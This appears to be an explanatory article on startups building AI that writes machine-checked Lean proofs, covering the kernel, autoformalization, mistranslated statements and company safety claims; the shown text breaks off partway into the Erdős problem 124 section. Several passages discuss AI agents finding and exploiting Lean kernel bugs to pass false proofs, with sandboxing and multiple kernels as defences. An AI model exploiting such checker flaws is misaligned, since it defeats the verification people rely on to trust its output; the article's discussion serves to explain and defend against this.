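# Verified-reasoning startups and the safety claims made for AI that writes machine-checked mathematics

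## How a computer checks a proof written by AI

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs as code, which a computer can check step by step. For decades specialists wrote that code by hand, which was slow. AI models can now write it too, and since 2023 several companies, including Harmonic, Morph Labs, Math Inc, Axiom and Theorem, have set out to build AI whose reasoning a computer can check this way. Some of them say the approach makes AI safer. How much it could do for safety depends on what is established by a check in Lean, the proof assistant and programming language that most of these companies use.

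Computers can now check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

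### A statement, a proof and a kernel

A much smaller theorem shows the parts. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, use it to introduce Lean:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line labels the theorem `swap` and gives its formal statement, the exact claim that the proof has to establish. It means that for any two propositions P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The second line is the proof, written as a function. Its input is a proof of "P and Q", which is a pair made up of `hp`, a proof of P, and `hq`, a proof of Q. Its output is the same pair in the opposite order, which is a proof of "Q and P".

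Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement. If the second line had ended in `⟨hp, hq⟩`, the check would fail, because the first place in the pair requires a proof of Q and `hp` is a proof of P. The style of the proof and the comments around it don't affect the result.

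Hardly anyone writes proof objects directly for longer theorems. People and models use tactics, small programs that build the proof object step by step. Two tactics are enough to prove `swap`: `intro P Q h` names the assumption `h`, and `simp [h]` uses it to simplify the goal. Between tactics, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals.

Tactics can be complicated and can have bugs, so the kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, checks the finished proof object and accepts or rejects it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own kernel, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Lean's reference manual lists three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, and gives a command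 that prints the axioms behind any theorem. An unfinished proof appears in that output as an extra axiom.

A statement and its proof are separate things, though people tend to call both "a theorem". *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the hypothesis's two-line formal statement from Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain. A statement will compile whether or not it is true. For example, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about Lean, contains a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. The statement compiles, but a proof of it never will.

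### The generate-and-check loop

These systems share a search loop, which is described most fully for AlphaProof, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2024. A neural network receives the proof state as text, proposes a handful of tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic. The program discards those that fail, and each one that works produces a new proof state, from which the network proposes more tactics. The attempts form a tree, and the program concentrates on the branches that look most promising. If a tactic splits a goal in two, the search has to prove both parts. The search stops when it has a complete proof or reaches its computing limit. Finally, standard Lean rechecks the whole file, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on the three standard axioms.

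AlphaProof discards a tactic that fails. Systems built around general language models usually use the error to revise the proof. The model writes a whole proof or a long stretch of one, Lean compiles it, and the system adds any error message to the model's input for the next attempt. For the faulty version of `swap`, the message would give the line and show that `hp` has type P where type Q is required.

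Accepted proofs can then improve the model. AlphaProof's training program collected every proof and disproof that Lean had verified and adjusted the network to make the tactics in them more likely, while failed attempts contributed nothing. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here each tactic subtracted one point from the reward, so shorter proofs scored better. A kernel is useful for this training because nobody has to grade the work. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) pointed out that a formal proof checker gives a clear signal of success, which a proof in ordinary prose lacks. For prose, Hubert and colleagues list the alternatives of comparing final answers with known solutions or having another fallible system judge the steps.

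### Why nobody has to trust the model

The kernel's verdict depends only on the proof object and the statement, so it doesn't matter whether the object came from a careful mathematician or from a model that guesses. *What is the kernel?* takes this principle, the "de Bruijn criterion", from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. Under it, one can believe a proof by relying on the small checker at the end, regardless of any bugs in the search that found the proof. A model whose guesses are nearly always wrong can therefore still be useful. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, four problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. DeepMind had a language model produce hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted the vast majority of the wrong ones. The candidates included the right answer to all four problems,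 and AlphaProof proved it for three of them.

A Lean file is a program that can run arbitrary code while it compiles and redefine notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean. Lean's manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure. Someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the bare proof object. Outside the sandbox, one or more kernels check the object, and comparator confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement. According to the manual, users must still trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement, and assume that the kernels don't all share a bug.

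Kernel bugs are a concern because an AI agent told to prove something hard might, in principle, look for one and exploit it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding these bugs, and Lean's developers published accounts of such bugs twice in August 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the worry theoretical so far because he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug unless someone asked it to.

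The developers have responded with more kernels, written independently in different programming languages, and with one called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and the proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Still, a false theorem would now get through only if several unrelated programs all accepted it. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, two tools matched its statement against Mathlib's, and several kernels accepted it.

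Checking a proof also takes far less computation than finding one. At every step, a search chooses from an open-ended set of tactics, most of which don't lead to a proof, while a checker only follows the steps already written. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), and each of its three Olympiad solutions then needed two to three days of further training on variants of the problem. Con-leche, by contrast, checked the entire Riemann proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, as Sutherland records. An independent kernel called nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads.

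Checking a very large proof can still require a powerful computer. The kernel can start only once somebody has compiled the code, and when Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician who wrote the Xena post ran out of memory on his own machine. He finished the job on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura expects the current method of rechecking with outside kernels to fail for the billion-line libraries that some people now propose.

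### Autoformalization

The checking described so far begins with a formal statement, but mathematicians state their problems in ordinary language. Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. If a model translates a textbook proof badly, the kernel rejects the result, but if it translates the statement badly, the kernel may well accept a correct proof of the wrong claim, because it cannot check whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the English one.

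DeepMind handled translation and proof separately. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand and AlphaProof did the proving. For training, a separate language model turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Hubert and colleagues had about three Lean experts judge a sample of the translations, and on 50 representative Olympiad problems the model's single attempt was right 60% of the time. That was accurate enough for training, because AlphaProof can still prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, but it would not be accurate enough for someone who wanted an answer to the original question.

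The idea of combining a translator with a prover is older than the companies. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) mentions work on learned autoformalization from 2014. Much of the field's ambition came from a proposal in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020). Christian Szegedy was then at Google and later became chief scientist of Morph Labs. In a draft of the paper, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and argued that the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician first. Translating by hand was far too slow to produce the training data, since the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years. His system would instead generate several candidate translations of each statement, try to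 prove or refute them all, and learn from the ones that worked. As its reasoning improved, so would its translations, which would give it more material to reason about. He also recognized that if the filter was too weak, the system would train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse.

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues found that language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that AlphaProof and a companion geometry system had scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof used part of Szegedy's feedback loop. A low-powered version of AlphaProof tested whether new translations were equivalent to the experts' translations, and those that passed became training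 data for the translator.

AlphaProof is no longer the latest system. By April 2026, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's system had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, and Axiom's had solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. In November, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gave instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

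### Alignment, containment and safety rationales

*Alignment*, a term from AI safety, comes up throughout the debate about these companies. An AI system is aligned if its own aims and behavior are what its developers or users intend. When asked for a proof, an aligned model tries to produce it, while a misaligned one might look for a kernel bug that lets a false proof pass.

*Containment*, or boxing, means limiting what an AI system can do to the world, whatever its aims. The sandbox around an untrusted Lean file is a small example. A larger one would be a powerful model that has no internet connection and can only output proofs for a kernel to check.

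Here, a safety rationale means a reason to think that this kind of AI lowers the risk from AI. Showing that the product works well is not enough, since a more accurate system is not automatically less dangerous. In his introduction to *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview with Harmonic's founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz offers the rationale that if a system's outputs are verifiable, people could trust a superintelligence without understanding how it works inside. The summary of another interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), presents formal reasoning as "a robust path toward AI safety", on the grounds that the informal reasoning of current models is open to error and subversion. The first rationale concerns what people can safely accept from a model they do not understand, and the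 second concerns how the model reasons, so evidence for one need not support the other.

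## The companies, their systems and their stated aims

The companies that make these claims all pair a model with a proof assistant, but for different purposes. Harmonic is trying to build a reasoner that makes no false statements. Math Inc translates existing mathematics into Lean, Axiom is trying to automate mathematical discovery, and Theorem works on software. The announcements can make it hard to tell how much of the work humans did. For the early results, the best evidence comes from Lean users who publicly questioned the companies.

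### Harmonic

Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic in 2023. Tenev is chief executive of the trading company Robinhood, and Achim previously led the autonomous-driving startup Helm.ai. Achim runs Harmonic, while Tenev is its executive chairman, which OODA Loop's *Robinhood CEO’s AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* describes as a non-operating role. In a July 2025 press release, Harmonic called its system, Aristotle, the only AI model built from the ground up to be "hallucination-free". The company calls its goal mathematical superintelligence, which the release defines as AI rooted in mathematics that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations".

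Harmonic has raised $295 million in three rounds: $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025, and then $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Nvidia joined the third round late, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026). At that point Harmonic had fewer than 30 employees and was still letting programmers use Aristotle for free.

Aristotle has three parts. The first is a proof search that works much like AlphaProof's. Searching tactic by tactic goes badly when a proof depends on an idea many steps away, so a second part drafts an informal proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas (intermediate results), translates them into Lean and passes them to the search. If the search can't prove some of them, the system revises the plan and tries again. The draft can contain mistakes because Lean's kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma,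 so trying to prove one only wastes time. The third part is a separate module for geometry problems, whose engine, Yuclid, Harmonic has released as open-source software.

At the 2025 Olympiad this combination solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, with formally verified solutions. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* presents the result as a step toward other uses, including code that people would not have to check. Tenev told Axios that he expects AI to write the vast majority of software and hardware, and formal methods to verify it. Aristotle has since proved a version of Erdős problem 124. In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to C software and chip designs, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*.

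### Morph Labs and Math Inc

Morph Labs and Math Inc are separate companies that share a founder, Jesse Han. AI Engineer's *Jesse Han* lists him as the founder of Morph Labs and as co-founder and chief executive of Math Inc. Han studied under Thomas Hales, the mathematician behind the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and then worked on AI theorem proving at OpenAI. In 2023 he introduced Morph Prover, a conversational assistant for Lean, and acknowledged that it sometimes made up lemmas.

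Morph now mainly sells cloud computing for AI agents. Its software can copy a running virtual machine into hundreds of replicas, so many agents can try different continuations from the same point. This suits proof search. AI Engineer's *Morph Labs* describes Morph as an infrastructure partner for Gauss, Math Inc's formalization agent. One Gauss workload ran thousands of agents at once, each with its own copy of Lean.

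Math Inc started in the late summer of 2025, but its list of milestones begins with a result from that June, which Morph had announced under the name Trinity. The mathematical research therefore seems to have moved from Morph to Math Inc. The stated aim moved too. Morph wrote of "verified superintelligence" when it launched Trinity, and VCBacked's *Math* says that Math Inc is scaling autoformalization to enable it. In its launch post, Morph also introduced the phrase "trustless alignment" for the safety it expected from checking every output.

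VCBacked, a database of startup funding, lists $15 million in total funding for Math Inc, from a seed round announced in March 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also supports the company. Morph's chief scientist, Christian Szegedy, has since become co-founder and chief executive of another company, according to AletheAI's *Leadership*.

#### Trinity and the abc conjecture

Trinity formalized a theorem related to the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is called the radical, and it is usually larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210. For 3 + 125 = 128, however, the radical is only 30. The conjecture is that for any ε greater than zero, only finitely many triples have a radical below c^(1−ε).

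Trinity's theorem is much weaker than the conjecture. For any ε between 0 and 1/100, the number of exceptional triples with all three numbers up to N is at most C × N^(2/3), for some constant C and all large enough N. The total number of triples grows like N². When N is a million, there are about 300 billion triples, while N^(2/3) is 10,000. Exceptions are therefore very rare, but the theorem leaves open whether there are infinitely many, which is the question in the conjecture.

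Trinity's proof ran to 3,599 lines of Lean and followed a human-written plan of 67 lemmas. Srinivas (2025) opened a discussion among Lean users, *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, by asking how often people had edited that plan to get the result they wanted. Jason Rute said the announcement made it sound as if Trinity had started from the paper alone. Others who had followed the launch talk said that a person wrote the plan and that the team extended it when the system couldn't prove certain lemmas, though apparently not often. Kevin Buzzard believed the plan gave each statement and the earlier statements it relied on, but no proofs. If he is right, people supplied the structure of the argument and Trinity filled in every step.

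Bhavik Mehta separately checked whether the Lean statement was a correct translation of the problem. He and a colleague had written their own definitions for the same problem before any AI was involved. He used Lean to confirm that Trinity's definitions matched theirs, then ran the code through an independent checking tool, which it passed. This is about as good as a check on a translation gets, but it was possible only because experts had already written the definitions by hand.

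#### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

Gauss's first large result, in September 2025, was a formalization of the strong prime number theorem. The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and the strong version puts a tighter bound on the error. The formalization was about 25,000 lines long and took about three weeks, while volunteers had been working on a related project for about 18 months. Rute thought this comparison could irritate people. The volunteers were learning Lean as they went and writing code for other people to maintain and reuse.

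People did much of the work here too. In the public thread *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc explained that people had written the plan and had broken difficult steps into smaller ones when the agent got stuck (Poiroux, 2025). They also checked the most important Lean statements by hand. One participant thought many of the lemmas were so small that a mathematician would leave them unstated.

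Rute asked what happened when the agent mistranslated a lemma, and gave a made-up example. The agent is meant to state that 1/2 is less than 1 and writes `1/2 < 1`, but Lean reads this as whole-number division, where 1/2 is 0. The kernel accepts a proof because the lemma is true, but the lemma is useless for the real argument. Poiroux replied that this had happened a few times. The agent sometimes skipped the faulty lemma and sometimes used it in later steps, and people had to step in when a mistranslated statement could not be proved.

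Participants in the thread also found a weakness in the code. Filippo Nuccio searched it for Lean's two main devices for organizing concepts and found neither. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic, and thought that a project with many new definitions, such as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, "would be a very different beast". This fairly described the limits of autoformalization at the time, but a general model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem less than a year later.

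#### The sphere-packing dispute

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, later started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. They and several other mathematicians wrote a detailed plan and a large body of Lean code, and invited volunteers to claim pieces of the work.

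Math Inc began working with Hariharan's team in November 2025 and contributed some smaller results. Hariharan told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, that the communication then stopped. Early in 2026 Gauss proved the rest of the eight-dimensional case in five days. Hariharan's team had spent two years on the project and had planned to leave part of it for a student's undergraduate thesis. "It was our project," he said. Poiroux replied that Math Inc was a very small team that had turned to improving its AI, and that it had used the proof as a test without expecting the system to finish it. He accepted that this could look like deliberate secrecy from outside and promised more care in future. The two sides are now working together.

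The complaint was about credit and communication, and Hariharan did not dispute the proof. But people also learn Lean through projects like his, and someone who knows Lean has to check that an AI's formal statements express the intended mathematics. If companies finish such projects before students get to them, fewer people may be able to do that checking.

Gauss worked more independently on the 24-dimensional proof than on the eight-dimensional one. Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* says that in eight dimensions Gauss completed the mathematicians' project, which they estimated would have taken another six months with existing tools. For 24 dimensions, Gauss received only the original paper and searched the literature as needed. That work took two weeks and produced about 120,000 lines. The full formalization has about 200,000 lines, after Gauss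 cut it from a peak of 500,000. Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, an account by one of the company's investors, credits Gauss with all 200,000 lines and says that no humans were in the loop. This is wrong for the eight-dimensional case, where Gauss built on other people's plan and code.

### Axiom

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, started raising money for Axiom in 2025, before she had a product. The company launched that October with $64 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). It raised another $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its staff includes the number theorist Ken Ono and François Charton, an early researcher on AI for mathematics.

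Axiom says on its mission page that it is building "the verified discovery engine", an AI mathematician that finds its own problems. A conjecturer would propose statements that might be true, and a prover would try to prove them while another process looked for counterexamples. Statements that were proved or disproved would go into a library for use in the next round, and both successes and failures would become training data. Hong told Thought Economics that conjecturing is still an open research problem. Lean can check a proof, but it gives no indication of whether an unproved statement is worth pursuing.

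Axiom's aims extend beyond mathematics. TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hong, describes verified AI as infrastructure for trustworthy code and reasoning. The summary adds that the company is betting that progress toward superintelligence is possible without first solving interpretability, the problem of understanding what goes on inside a model.

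The company's prover, AxiomProver, takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate program then checks. Hong said it scored 90 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, which would have beaten all of the roughly 4,000 people who took the contest a year earlier. TBPN Digest reports a perfect 120. Each of the 12 problems is worth ten points, so the most likely explanation is that Hong was counting nine solutions and the system finished the other three later. If so, the lower score is the fairer comparison with human results, because people have only six hours.

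Research problems are a better guide to the company's stated aim. By late May 2026, five journals had accepted papers that contained AxiomProver's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. People wrote the papers, and each came with a Lean proof. Ono said that in some cases the system had produced a complete proof of an open problem by itself in about 24 hours.

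#### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's largest result is a translation of known mathematics. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and every finite group breaks down into indivisible ones called simple groups. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families "of Lie type", and 26 that belong to no family. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

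On October 26, 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The company's engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which runs to 43.1 million lines. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 people and draws on 715 papers and books. One of the project's four core contributors is Bhavik Mehta, which is also the name of the expert who had checked Trinity's definitions.

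Most of the problems the agents found in the published proof were misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the old proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's version proves it in a different way. Experts had relied on the old argument for decades, so finding the flaw is good evidence that formalization catches errors human readers miss.

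By August 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University had already formalized four important theorems on the path to the classification, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The team's agents wrote about 994,000 lines of code in seven months. One of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalize by hand. 韩 reported that a complete proof was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced one less than two months later.

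### Theorem, Logical Intelligence and &Truth

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal launched Theorem through the startup program Y Combinator in 2025. The company focuses mainly on software, and its founders put safety near the center of their pitch. They expect AI to write far more code than people can review, and they expect attackers to use AI too. They therefore regard models as untrusted sources of code, and want checks strong enough that people can use that code in critical systems without understanding how the model behaves in general.

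Logical Intelligence, led by its founder, Eve Bodnia, differs more in the kind of model it uses. Language models write an answer one piece at a time, whereas the company's energy-based model, Kona, scores a whole candidate solution by how badly it breaks the problem's constraints, then searches for one with a better score. The company hopes this approach will suit systems where mistakes are dangerous.

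One recent entrant is &Truth, a public benefit corporation founded in early 2026. In October it announced $70 million in seed funding for tools that check software against formal requirements. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital, whom the company did not name.

| Company | Founders and start | Reported funding | System | Stated aim |
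|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, 2023 | $295 million | Aristotle | Mathematical superintelligence |
| Morph Labs | Jesse Han, by 2023 | — | Trinity; Morph Cloud | Verified superintelligence |
| Math Inc | Jesse Han and colleagues, 2025 | $15 million | Gauss | Verified superintelligence, through autoformalization |
| Axiom | Carina Hong, 2025 | $264 million | AxiomProver | A "verified discovery engine" |
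| Theorem | Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, by 2025 | — | Software verification tools | Safe use of AI-written code |
| Logical Intelligence | Eve Bodnia | — | Kona | AI that respects explicit constraints |
| &Truth | Early 2026 | $70 million | Software verification tools | Code with proofs that others can inspect |

### Comparison with general models

In 2025 there was a reasonable case for building a company around formal mathematics. General models had not yet beaten experts at advanced mathematics, and The Information reported that some founders saw this as an opening. Hong said that general models were poor at autoformalization because they had seen very little Lean code. Hong also said that a small company could compete because a system that can check its own work needs less computing power to become reliable.

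The 2025 Olympiad gave early evidence against this case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each entered a general language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and each solved five of the six problems, as many as Aristotle. A model therefore did not need Lean to find proofs at that level. But experts had to mark the prose solutions by reading them line by line, while a kernel could check Aristotle's.

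General models then moved on to open research problems. In May 2026 a general model from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) lists this and other results from the following months, and notes that the models found most of them informally and that the Lean proofs came afterward. The new argument in the unit distance proof is short, but it depends on a branch of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. A Lean proof that assumed two results from that branch needed about 33,000 lines, and one that proved everything needed 1.2 million.

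In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which greatly weakens the argument that formal methods are the cheap way to get strong results. Checking is still useful, however. The paper reports that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

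General models have also become good at Lean itself, which is a harder challenge for the specialist companies to meet. In August 2026 an internal version of Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Dahme had argued that the ability to produce formalizations of hundreds of thousands of lines would be the hardest for competitors to copy. Claude's proof is 65 times as long as Gauss's sphere-packing code.

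Proving the Riemann hypothesis went further, because there was no existing proof to translate. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, guided Claude through repeated attempts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his own expertise played a major role until near the end, when the model's work went beyond it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved a weaker result on the same question. Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only a short note and the Lean code. Without a kernel to check that code, mathematicians might have spent years deciding whether to believe the proof.

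Formal checking matters more than it did in 2025, since models now produce proofs that nobody can read. But specialist companies do not seem to be the only ones that can build systems to write these proofs. General models also write them, as do systems built by university teams. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a 16-year-old who settled combinatorial conjectures with a custom AI pipeline on her laptop.

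The specialists still have some advantages. Axiom's classification proof is more than twice as long as the Riemann proof, and it came with a list of errors that group theorists can use. Ono describes OpenAI's work as "complementary, but different", because Axiom pairs each formal proof with a readable article, which the Riemann proof lacked when it appeared. Asher points out that the next project can't simply build on the Fermat code, because it proves its prerequisites only in the special cases it needs. He supports a proposal by Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Math Inc, for one shared library of all known mathematics, which Lichtman thinks would take about 10 billion lines.

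That would be useful work, but it isn't obvious that a company should lead it, or that anyone should hurry. Lichtman himself wants universities, governments, philanthropists and the large laboratories to coordinate the work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include several of the people who know Lean best, like the idea of a large formal library but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

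The Lean kernel checks a proof from Claude exactly as it checks one from Aristotle. Any laboratory that asks its model to write Lean therefore gets whatever protection comes from checking proofs. An argument that Harmonic's or Math Inc's specialist systems are safer than general-purpose models has to rest on some other difference, such as how the companies train their models or how narrowly they use them.

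## Does a checked proof make an answer free of hallucination?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. In a July 2025 press release, Harmonic called Aristotle "hallucination-free", promised to replace "probabilistic guesses with provable solutions", and recommended the system for high-stakes real-world work. Tudor Achim said on The Cognitive Revolution that with Aristotle "the output is always correct".

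When a user asks a question in English, this claim depends on four premises: Aristotle gives its answer as a Lean proof, the kernel never accepts a faulty proof, the formal statement means what the user asked, and any English explanation matches the proof. Vlad Tenev mentioned the second and third in the same interview, when he said that a Lean check removes the need for human review provided that the kernel has no bug and nobody made a mistake in setting up the statement.

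Several independent kernels are now in use, so a kernel bug is the smallest of these worries. The other premises are about things a kernel doesn't check. Achim compared a Lean proof to a list of chess moves leading from one position to another. A referee can confirm that every move is legal without knowing whether the players set up the position they meant to study.

### Mistakes inside the search

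Harmonic doesn't claim that the language models inside Aristotle avoid mistakes. Achim said the part that drafts informal proofs makes "enormous quantities" of mistakes. He called hallucinations a key part of a reasoning system because they let a model explore ideas that no human has written down. He thinks the search for a hallucination-free language model "doesn't really make much sense", and that the sensible approach is to pair the model with a system that verifies its work.

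That is a reasonable position, but it is narrower than the claim in the press release, which called an AI model "hallucination-free." It would be more accurate to say that Aristotle's models hallucinate a great deal and the kernel keeps their false steps out of the finished proof.

Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, doesn't think verification is mainly about removing errors either. Her company also sees it as a way to find new mathematics.

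### A mistranslation that passes the check

A formal statement can look right and mean something else. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so a result that would be negative becomes 0. Lean therefore computes 3 − 5 as 0 and (3 − 5) + 5 as 5, while ordinary arithmetic gives −2 and 3.

Now take this theorem, in which `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers and `omega` is a tactic for simple arithmetic:

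```
theorem restore (a b : ℕ) : b ≤ (a - b) + b := by omega
```

The theorem appears to mean that if you subtract b from a and then add b back, the result is at least b. In ordinary arithmetic the result is a, so the theorem would mean that a is never smaller than b, which is false when a is 3 and b is 5. Lean accepts the proof because, with its version of subtraction, subtracting b and adding it back gives whichever of a and b is larger. If you replace `ℕ` with `ℤ`, the symbol for the integers, the statement becomes false and no proof of it will pass.

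A translation error can also make a true statement appear false. In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b always equals a. A system that translated this rule using natural numbers could disprove it with 3 and 5 as the counterexample, giving the user a correct proof that a basic rule of arithmetic fails.

An experienced Lean user would probably catch this error, but others are harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) The first translation is faithful. The second omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The third reverses the order of two phrases, so it says only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large, which is trivially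 true because x can be y itself. Lean's compiler accepts all three statements. The English sentence also omits the condition that the set is not empty, so the most literal translation is the false one, and a good translator has to add the missing condition.

*Sage* (2026), a paper on correcting such errors, lists other faults that a compiler misses, such as empty placeholders and questions that already contain their answers.

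People who can't read Lean are the most exposed to these mistakes. Harmonic presents autoformalization as a way for Aristotle to work with mathematicians and educators who may not know the language. In the accompanying demonstration, Harmonic gave Aristotle both the English and formal statements of a 2001 Olympiad problem, so it didn't test whether Aristotle could translate the question correctly.

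### Erdős problem 124

A disputed result in late 2025 showed that an announcement can mislead people even when the proof is correct and its formal statement is accurate. Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. On November 30, Nguyễn (2025) told other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that Aristotle had proved problem 124 "all by itself" and asked whether this was a big deal. Tenev posted that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

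The problem involves a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and, for each base, the numbers whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. In base 4 these are 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of one such number from each base. For example, 6 is 1 from base 3 plus 5 from base 4 plus 0 from base 7. The bases must be at least 3, and if you subtract 1 from each base and add up the reciprocals of the results, the total must be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

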